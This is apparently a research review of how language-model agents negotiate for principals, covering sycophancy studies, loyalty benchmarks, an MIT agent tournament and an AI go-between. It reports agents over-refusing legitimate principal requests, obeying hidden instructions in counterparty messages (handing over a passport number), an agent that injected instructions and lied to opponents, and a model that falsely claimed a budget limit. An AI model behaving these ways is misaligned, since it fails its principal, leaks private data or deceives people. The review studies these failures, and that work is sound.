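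The difference between the two rewards was clearer for losses. In the second project, the reward for a deal below the seller's minimum was no lower than the reward for walking away. After reinforcement learning, the smaller of its two models accepted such deals against GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of the cases with no bargaining zone, up from 0.5 per cent. Against o3-mini, it accepted them in 6.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues heavily penalised overspending, and it almost disappeared.

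Training can therefore make the same model soft or firm, and can teach it to respect a limit or ignore one. Before Liu and colleagues trained it, the model was an ordinary instruction-following assistant that opened close to its budget and conceded immediately. That counts against the idea that assistant training makes models stubborn on their principal's behalf, at least over prices. It does not show that assistant training made this model soft, because nobody ran the same negotiations with a version from before assistant training. Both rewards also covered only a single sale. A shop that depends on returning customers would have to add the value of later sales to the reward, because a reward based on one deal does not encourage the seller to keep customers willing to return.

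## Whom the agent tries to please: the principal or the other side

A negotiating agent might try to please the client who briefed it or the counterparty who is writing to it. If it tries harder to please the client, it will probably be too firm, and if it tries harder to please the counterparty, too soft. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model flatters people or agrees with them too much. Most of their experiments involve only the user, so they don't show whom an agent tries harder to please when there are two people.

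### How raters can teach a model to agree

In a 2022 study, Ethan Perez and colleagues described the user to a model before asking it a question. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that some models gave the answer that suited the user's views more than 90 per cent of the time. Models trained without human feedback did this about as often as models trained with it, so part of the habit probably comes from training on ordinary text. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described other forms of sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees, and suggested that training on human preferences encourages them.

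In that training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that take their side, the assistant learns to take people's side.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in datasets that developers use for such training. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones. If whether one answer to a request validates the user is independent of whether the other does, raters chose the validating answer about 55 per cent of the time when only one did so.

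That is a slight preference, but training can magnify it. In the standard model of such choices, a rater prefers one answer to another with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)),

where *d* is the difference in their rewards. A probability of 55 per cent corresponds to *d* = 0.2. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the validating answer by exp(*d*/*β*), where *β* measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. With *β* at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that used to validate its users half the time now does so 88 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical result exactly, and the preference was weaker in another dataset, where 5 per cent of the preferred answers and 4 per cent of the rejected ones validated the user.

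These raters were judging advice to themselves. Their choices don't show that people reward a model for pressing their case against somebody else.

### Opinion, side and speaker

Suppose a landlord has kept $400 of a tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet. If the tenant tells a model that the law entitles her to three times the deposit, and the model agrees even though she is wrong, it is deferring to her opinion. If she only describes the quarrel, and the model finds the landlord at fault because she is the one asking, it is favouring her side, which is role sycophancy. If she sends the model to negotiate, and it accepts the landlord's claim that $150 would be fair because he is the one talking to it, it is deferring to the speaker.

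Role sycophancy would make the tenant's agent too firm, because it would overrate her case, while deference to the speaker would make it too soft. Deference to her opinion could do either, since the agent would fight if she felt wronged and settle if she said she was tired of the dispute.

Most tests of sycophancy measure deference to opinion, and the better ones also check whether a model can change its answer when it should. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores models on whether they accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. A negotiating agent needs the same selectivity, because an agent that resists everything the landlord writes will also reject a good offer.

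Some evidence suggests that models defer to whoever is speaking to them. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a counterargument more often when it arrives as the user's next message than when they see both answers together and have to judge between them. The speaker in that experiment was also the user, so the result doesn't show which role the model was deferring to. In a negotiation, the speaker and the user are different parties, but the difference isn't always clear to the model. Chat models learn from conversations in which the other speaker is nearly always the user, and the software behind an agent may deliver the other side's messages in the format used for user messages. The model can then tell only from its briefing that these messages don't come from its principal.

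### The same quarrel told by each party

The most direct test of whether models favour the user's side shows them the same conflict from both sides. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged that none of these writers were. GPT-4o then retold each story in the first person from the other party's point of view. Eleven models read each version separately and had to answer only whether the narrator was at fault.

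On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the quarrels. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for the small model Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models affirm whichever side the user presents.

This could be role sycophancy, but the two versions don't describe quite the same dispute. In Klem and Peters's example, a fifteen-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. The mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. Someone who read only her account could reasonably decide she did nothing wrong, without wishing to please anyone.

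Ordinary mistakes can produce the same result. A model that clears 90 per cent of the innocent narrators and wrongly clears 20 per cent of the guilty ones will clear both narrators in 18 per cent of the pairs if its errors are unrelated. That is a higher rate than Claude's or Gemini's. It would help to know how often the models blamed both narrators, but the score excludes those pairs.

Cheng and colleagues also ran something close to a control, rewriting the posts in the third person so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. If models clear the narrator because the narrator is the user, they should clear that person much less often in this version.

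| | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% |

The rate barely moved, but the tone was less sympathetic in the third person. GPT-4o validated both parties in 69 per cent of the quarrels told in the first person and 29 per cent of those told in the third. The narrator's identity therefore seems to have affected how kindly the models spoke much more than whom they blamed. This is evidence against a large role effect on verdicts, though a model may still have guessed that the person asking was the person in the story. *ELEPHANT* also reports that some models kept answering with "you" after a story was rewritten in the third person. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), which studied ambiguous situations instead of clear wrongdoing, found that models agreed more with first-person accounts than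 with third-person ones.

In spring 2026, Klem and Peters repeated the both-sides test with newer models and 1,000 of the quarrels. They put the same questions to each model through both the API and the consumer app.

| Cleared both narrators | Programmers' interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

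Through the programmers' interface, the three American models did about as well as the versions Cheng and colleagues tested a year earlier. In the apps, they cleared both narrators roughly twice as often, while DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction by 39 points. The hidden instructions that companies add to their apps, for instance to sound warm, may explain the American models' increase, but Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps caused it.

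A model's partiality can vary even after training. Researchers nearly always use the API, as 96 per cent of the 113 studies in one review did, so an agent inside a consumer app may lean further towards its user than the published experiments suggest.

A model that sides with its user can also make a dispute harder to settle even if it does none of the bargaining. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people became less willing to take responsibility and apologise after a model had endorsed what they did. If a model spends the evening telling a tenant that she is right, she may tell her agent to refuse $300. The agent would then refuse only because she told it to, after the earlier sycophancy had hardened her position.

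### An agent with two conversations

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test in which an agent talks to its principal in one channel and to a counterparty in another. A second language model plays the counterparty, and it probes, flatters and invents deadlines. In one case, the principal is selling a used car for $15,000 but would reluctantly take $12,000 from a serious buyer. The agent must not reveal the lower price. Li and Shi distinguish six ways the agent can fail.

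| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaking | Telling the buyer that the seller would take $12,000 |
| Capitulating | Accepting $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Signalling weakness | Saying that the seller "seems pretty motivated" |
| Leaking in writing | Drafting an advertisement that mentions the $12,000 |
| Betraying a third party | Naming a witness who asked for anonymity |
| Over-refusing | Declining to give a coworker a bread recipe that the principal wants to share |

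The last of these is a control. Without it, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Thirteen models played out 36 situations under three prompts. The first prompt had no advice on loyalty, the second added seven loyalty rules, and the third added those rules plus a tag identifying the speaker. The table shows how often the models failed in any way, averaged over repeated runs, and how often they made the two most common kinds of mistake.

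| Models | Any failure | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet | 6–20% | 14% | 12% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46% | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Qwen3.5-27B | 54%, 71%, 75% | 67% | 3% |

The three models in the last row hardly ever leaked anything, which could be mistaken for strong loyalty. But an agent that won't hand over a bread recipe fails its principal without helping anyone else. Li and Shi did not test these models on ordinary requests with no counterparty, so they may simply be cautious everywhere.

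Li and Shi give no separate rate for capitulation, so we can't tell how often the models caved. Their design also can't detect an agent that is too firm about an offer. In the published examples of capitulation, the principal has already ruled out the concession. One principal is a software buyer who will not sign tonight, and another is a product manager who cannot accept a weaker security standard. Holding out is correct in both cases, so an agent that never concedes anything would pass. The control for over-refusal consists of harmless requests, with no good offer that the agent should accept.

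One of the seven loyalty rules even requires excessive firmness. Under this rule, an agent whose principal has a minimum of $12,000 must not accept $12,000 and should make a higher counteroffer. If the buyer has only $12,000, an agent that follows the rule to the end loses a sale the principal would have accepted.

Liu tested these rules on the model Qwen3.5-9B in his own benchmark of consumer negotiations. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent. The agent revealed confidential information in fewer episodes, down from 54 to 35 per cent, but the share in which it reached the right outcome without breaking a duty also fell, from 30 to 23 per cent. Here, rules that included an appeal to loyalty did make an agent serve its principal worse, because it closed fewer deals. But the loyalty came from the prompt, so this is scenario compliance. We also can't tell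 which rule caused the harm, because another one told the agent to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger.

The rules also did little for most models in Li and Shi's own test. Li and Shi credit the rules with holding Claude Sonnet to a failure rate of 19.4 per cent, but that figure averages all three prompts, and the model already failed 19 per cent of the time without any rules. With the rules, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25 to 12 per cent, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 44 to 76 per cent.

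The rules also made agents lose track of whom they were serving. In 9 of 12 extra test cases, an agent given the rules refused something its principal had asked for, such as help drafting her self-review, apparently because it took her for the counterparty. The one-line tag naming the speaker cut this to 3 of 12, so an agent's apparent loyalty or disloyalty may sometimes result from a mistake about who is talking.

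Li and Shi call the habit of deferring to the current speaker the root cause of these failures. They attribute it to training on human feedback, but did not compare any model before and after that training. Their best support is a passage they quote from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" and found that this contributed to dishonest behaviour, so it dropped the exercise for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but scammers could fool it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. This suggests that Claude's training made it a rather soft negotiator unless Anthropic deliberately toughened it. The two versions probably differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the exercise.

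### Five duties from agency law

Liu's benchmark comes closer to measuring both errors, because it contains offers the agent should accept and offers it should refuse. A program checks the record of each negotiation for breaches of five duties from the American law of agency. The rates below are the lowest and highest among seventeen models.

| Duty | What the program counts as a failure | Rate |
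|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A deal worse than the principal's current limit | 1–26% |
| Obedience | A deal or a shared document that needed the principal's approval and did not have it | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis (revealing the limit or a weakness also counts) | 3–33% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty never offered | 0–27% |
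| Diligence | Not asking for a supervisor when an institution refuses to move | 25–93% of such cases |

An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. The models succeeded in 6 to 75 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 92 per cent for a careful script that Liu wrote as a reference.

The loyalty row shows how often agents gave in past the point where their principal would rather have walked away. The median model did so in 3 per cent of episodes. Liu does not report how often agents wrongly held out, but his deal rates allow a rough estimate. An acceptable deal existed in about 90 per cent of the scenarios. The median model reached a deal of any kind in 55 per cent, so it missed at least 39 per cent of the acceptable deals. The careful script missed about 9 per cent.

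Missed deals were therefore far more common than ruinous ones, but not all of them came from stubbornness. Some agents ran out of turns or drove the other side away, and one model often failed to write its moves in the required format. Institutions that stonewalled improved their offer only if the agent asked for a supervisor, and many agents never asked. These failures resemble weak bargaining skill more than excessive zeal.

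The deals that models reached suggest that they conceded too easily. Gemma-4-26B, the best model, closed a deal in 82 per cent of scenarios, as often as the careful script, but it captured 32 per cent of what a faithful agent could have gained above the principal's limit, compared with 70 per cent for the script.

Liu also tested what kind of pressure works by running each situation seven times with the same facts but a different tactic by the counterparty. Four of the tactics changed only the wording of the counterparty's messages, and the table compares these four with a cooperative counterparty.

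| Tactic | Change in episodes with a breach | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a deadline | +1 point | 0 |
| Citing a non-existent law or policy | 0 | +1 |
| Asking for private information on a pretext | +4 | −3 |
| Hiding an instruction to the agent in the message | +16 | −12 |

An agent that defers to whoever is speaking should give way to a deadline or a claim of authority, but neither had a detectable effect. Hidden instructions worked much better. In one case, the agent supplied a customer's passport number after the message said a compliance check required it, which is closer to obeying a command than to pleasing a person.

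The agents may still have deferred to the other side in ways the table doesn't show. It counts a breach only when an agent crosses a limit or reveals a secret, so it would miss an agent that accepted a slightly worse price from a pushy counterparty. The agents also knew the other side was an AI agent. In the experiment on blame, GPT-5.1 favoured itself more against another agent than against a person, so agents may also concede less to other agents than to people.

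### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) separates Claude's principals from everyone else in a conversation. It says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) ranks instructions by their source. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry authority, while those inside quoted text or tool output carry none by default. An agent that followed this rule would treat the request for a passport number as information about what the counterparty wants. The Model Spec also tells the model not to change its stance just to agree with the user.

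Neither document has a rule for when to accept an offer. Under both, the model should look past the literal wording of a request to what the person is trying to achieve, which would favour taking $240 for the bicycle. But this leaves the judgement to the model, and an agent that overrates its principal's case will sincerely conclude that she is better off holding out.

Under the constitution's standard of honesty, Claude should not tell even small lies, and this also affects commitment. An agent that calls $280 its final price while it is willing to take less has broken this standard, and it can then stay consistent only by refusing the $240. An honest agent avoids this problem by calling a price final only when its principal has decided that it is. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained for profit would fail this standard, because it claimed it could go no higher when it still had $26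 to spend.

### A test with three askers

None of this work shows role sycophancy in a negotiation. Preference data reward validation, and models often side with whoever tells the story, but their verdicts hardly changed when the storyteller was no longer the user. No experiment has tested whether this tendency affects decisions about offers. The nearest evidence on advice suggests the opposite of sycophancy, since o4-mini never endorsed its vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division. There is somewhat better evidence that models defer to the counterparty, based on the terms they accept and Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8, although poor bargaining skill could also explain much of it.

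An extension of the two-role test of over-advocacy could settle much of this. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) tests models with bets between the user and a friend, such as which mountain is the tallest, and asks for a one-word answer naming the winner. The facts are fixed, and one person's gain is the other's loss. Researchers could adapt this to the deposit case by giving a model the whole file and the landlord's offer of $300, then asking whether the tenant should accept. The question would come from the tenant in one version, the landlord in another, and someone with no stake in a third. In a fourth, the model would act as the tenant's agent and receive the offer directly from the landlord.

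Suppose the model recommends refusal in 40 per cent of runs when a neutral person asks and in 60 per cent when the tenant asks. The 20-point difference is role sycophancy. If the model then refuses in only 30 per cent of runs when it acts as her agent, something about the live negotiation has lowered the rate by 30 points. The most obvious explanation is deference to the landlord, which researchers could test by having the tenant relay his offer in her own words.

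In this example, the agent is biased towards its client but still ends up softer than the neutral adviser. The two tendencies can hide each other, so an agent that looks balanced may have both. An agent does not necessarily become firmer when the counterparty stops talking to it. When Shah and colleagues removed the conversation from their house sales and left only the numbers, the sellers gave away just as much. Agents might have been firmer in the crisis games than in the price negotiations because the opponent communicated mostly through signals and moves instead of pleading, but this result counts against that explanation.

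## Whether firmness serves the principal: a tournament and a neutral go-between

A principal cares about an agent's average result across all negotiations, including those that fail. Firmness tends to improve the terms of a deal but lower the chance of reaching one, so whether it helps the principal depends on which effect is larger. MIT researchers measured both effects in an online competition they held in February 2025.

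### Agents written for a tournament

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in those instructions. The prompt told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, then gave it a role, the facts of the case and the entrant's instructions.

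In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, which made 180,098 negotiations in all. The organisers judged agents on what they gained for themselves, what the two sides gained together, the impression they left on the other agent, and speed.

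In the chair sale, a store would pay the seller $40 for the chair and sell the buyer a similar one for $120. Any price in between was better for both sides than dealing with the store, and each agent knew its own alternative, yet 32 per cent of these negotiations failed. The failure rate was 25 per cent for the table, 31 per cent for the job and 37 per cent for the rental. The model, GPT-4o-mini, may account for many of these failures, since it also missed almost half of the possible deals in the price-bargaining test by Zhang and colleagues.

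One entrant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to win by ruthless tactics and to double down instead of retreating. In a published transcript, the agent is selling the chair to a buyer who says at the start that the store charges $120. The buyer offers $100, then $125. The agent demands $140, reveals that the store would pay it only $40, and calls a final offer of $120 laughable. The buyer leaves, and the seller gets only $40. With no later dealings to consider, refusing $125 made sense only if the chance of getting $140 was above 85 per cent, and a buyer who could pay $120 elsewhere had little reason to pay that much. The agent was too firm, but it was following its prompt.

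Another entrant's whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible". That agent asked $200 for the chair, revealed the $40 and never changed its price. Other agents were too soft. One buyer, who could have gone to the store, paid $126 and got a small cushion as a bonus.

### Better terms and fewer deals

A tough agent can get better prices on the deals it closes and still earn its principal less. Suppose a dominant seller gets $100 for the chair on average but closes only half of its negotiations, while a more accommodating seller gets $85 and closes 80 per cent. Compared with the store's $40, the dominant seller gains $60 per sale, or $30 per negotiation, and the accommodating one gains $45 per sale, or $36 per negotiation. The dominant seller would have to close more than 60 per cent of its negotiations to come out ahead. An owner who compared only average sale prices would wrongly pick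 the dominant seller, because failed negotiations don't count towards that average.

To see whether this happened in the competition, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each entrant's instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant assertiveness and pressing one's own interests. Each was rated on its own scale from 0 to 100, so an agent could score high on both. "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all and then exploit whatever it learned, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

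The table shows the difference in earnings that went with 50 extra points on each scale, calculated from the published regressions.

| Negotiation | Warmth, per deal closed | Warmth, all negotiations | Dominance, per deal closed | Dominance, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | −$6 | +$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Used chair | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 | +$3 |
| Employment contract | −33 points | +112 points | +28 points | No clear effect |
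| Rental contract | −90 points | +226 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The pattern in the example fits cold agents better than dominant ones. In three of the four scenarios, colder agents got better terms in the deals they closed but earned less overall, because they closed fewer. In the chair sale, dominant agents got better terms and also earned more overall. In the other scenarios, dominance made no clear difference overall.

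In Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions, dominance had no detectable effect on the rate of agreement in any scenario. They nevertheless write that dominant agents tend to cause impasses, and Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school, says much the same of aggressive ones. The evidence for this is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. Other agents did routinely walk away from the agent "The Art of the Deal", according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). But that agent scored 0 for warmth as well as 100 for dominance, so they may have left because of its coldness.

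These ratings are also an imperfect guide to firmness because they are based on the agent's instructions, not its behaviour. The seller who never moved from $200, for example, scored 0 for dominance. Together the two ratings explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations. The entrants also chose their own wording, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Adding the same friendly paragraph to a random half of the prompts would show how much of the advantage comes from warmth itself.

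In Walsh's article, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, suggests that warmth may matter less when the counterparty's alternatives are so poor that it has to stay even if the agent is rude.

The entrants seem to have expected toughness to get better results. The 157 who competed in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, after feedback from the first round, although warmer agents had earned more in that round. An agent's excessive firmness can therefore come from the instructions its principal writes, even if assistant training contributes nothing to it.

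Holding out is much safer for an agent that knows the other side's limit. An agent called "Inject+Voss" asked its opponents to list their offers, including their best and final one, and falsely told them that it could not see the list. One buyer wrote that it would go up to $120 for the chair. The agent accepted $120 and captured the whole bargaining zone. It came second in the competition for value claimed, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12 per cent. A principal who must deal with the same people again might not want such an agent.

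### A go-between with no side

A third party that both sides trust can learn such things without a trick. An *information fiduciary* is someone to whom each side can disclose sensitive information and who must not use it against them. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a model in this role with 344 people.

The participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In the control group, their deal was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for about three minutes and asked what else mattered to them. A second step combined the original deal and both interviews into a new proposal, which replaced the deal only if both people accepted it. The economist Howard Raiffa suggested this procedure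 in 1985 and called it *post-settlement settlement*.

The timing gives people a reason to be candid. A buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline safely, and the seller may want a quick transfer too.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, and both rejected it in only one. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale in the treatment group, compared with 4.90 in the control group. People in the treatment group also rated their agreements fairer, by 0.71 points. The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added terms that few of the original deals had mentioned, such as the closing date, payment and who would handle the transfer.

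Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the model routinely found improvements for both sides. That is plausible but not certain, because the case had no points for scoring the added terms. Participants had been told that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus would depend on the full agreement, so a longer contract may have looked more valuable to them. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from having been listened to.

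Earlier post-settlement systems achieved much less. In one study of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their agreement. Those pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, while people in the new experiment only had to answer questions and then accept or reject a proposal. However, the older study counted only real improvements, while the new one counted any proposal that both people accepted.

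The go-between is a useful contrast to an agent because, like the neutral adviser in the two-role test of over-advocacy, it has no side to over-weight. But this experiment can't show that neutrality is what helped. The model heard from both parties, while an agent normally hears from one. It also worked after the hardest question, the price, was settled, and it had no opponent to bargain with. The comparison group had no AI, so the experiment didn't test how a partisan agent would have done in the same position.

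A cleaner experiment would vary the role and the information separately. The same model would write proposals for the same pairs after reading either one interview or both, and after being told that it represents either the seller or nobody. If neutral proposals were accepted more often than the seller's side's proposals even when both were based on the same interviews, that would be evidence that taking a side is harmful. If only the second interview made a difference, the go-between's advantage came from having more information.

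### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Some principals would rather not hand over the decision. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let 243 people choose how far to rely on an AI in a trading game. Groups of three exchanged coloured chips whose value differed between players. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made a move that the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

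When asked which kind of help they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent none of them. Many of those who preferred the adviser liked keeping control. But only the delegate seemed to raise earnings. Groups in an earlier study without AI had captured 53.7 per cent of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

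The delegate's advantage is only suggestive. If the delegate had no effect, an advantage that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent after correcting for the fact that three kinds of help were tested. The advantage is also suspiciously large. Groups with access to the delegate captured roughly 62 per cent of the gains even though it made about half of their offers, while groups made up entirely of AI agents captured 59.5 per cent in simulations.

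Zhu and colleagues think people weakened the AI's good proposals. Players changed 29 per cent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, they kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96 per cent of the time. This explanation is incomplete, because successful AI-assisted offers were about as common and as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games. The bigger difference was in the offers people made without help, which were better in the delegate games. Perhaps stronger players chose to play the delegate games by hand. The adviser also took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, leaving its users less time to think.

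### What a principal can do

Telling the agent the principal's reservation value is the simplest remedy, but it is not enough. Every agent in the MIT competition knew its fallback, and about three in ten negotiations still failed. The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, also planned its objectives, concessions and bottom line before each negotiation. But an agent can set its own limit too high. In one chair sale, NegoMate planned to accept no less than $100, although its alternative was the $40 the store would pay. It got exactly $100, but if the buyer had stopped at $90, keeping to the plan would have cost the seller $50.

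An agent given only a reservation value knows which deals to refuse but not how much a good deal is worth. The chair's owner could add that $60 today is better than an even chance of $75, because failure means getting $40, which makes the gamble worth $57.50. Nobody seems to have tested an instruction like this. The closest evidence comes from the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to make a profit, which learned to keep sellers talking.

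A principal could also require the agent to ask before walking away. The owner of the chair would probably have overruled "The Art of the Deal" on seeing that the choice was between $125 and $40. The agent would need to report both figures, since an overconfident agent might say only that the buyer was bluffing. The principal could also require the agent to give the best case for accepting, since the law students who listed their own side's weaknesses settled more often.

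Agents in Liu's consumer benchmark may consult their principal, but the experiment did not compare agents that must ask before leaving to agents that can leave without asking. The adviser in the chip game is a poor substitute for this test because it involved the player in every move, not only in the decision to give up. Zhu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a "veto window", in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. If the counterparty knows about any such rule, the agent can't make a credible final offer, because it has to check with its owner.

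The neutral go-between has the best experimental support of these remedies, but only for people who have already made a deal. About eleven of the 172 pairs in Yang and Nyarko's experiment apparently reached no agreement, so the go-between had no chance to help them. If two agents were stuck on the price of the chair, it might suggest $80, and neither would have to concede first. But while the price is open, both sides have a reason to mislead it. If the seller claims to need at least $100 and the buyer claims to have only $60, the go-between will find no price that suits both, although anything from $40 to $120 would. Yang and Nyarko cite theoretical work showing that adding a mediator does not by itself make rational parties disclose what they know. Researchers could test how much this matters in practice by bringing in the go-between for a random half of the negotiations in which one side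 threatens to leave, and comparing how many in each half end in a deal.
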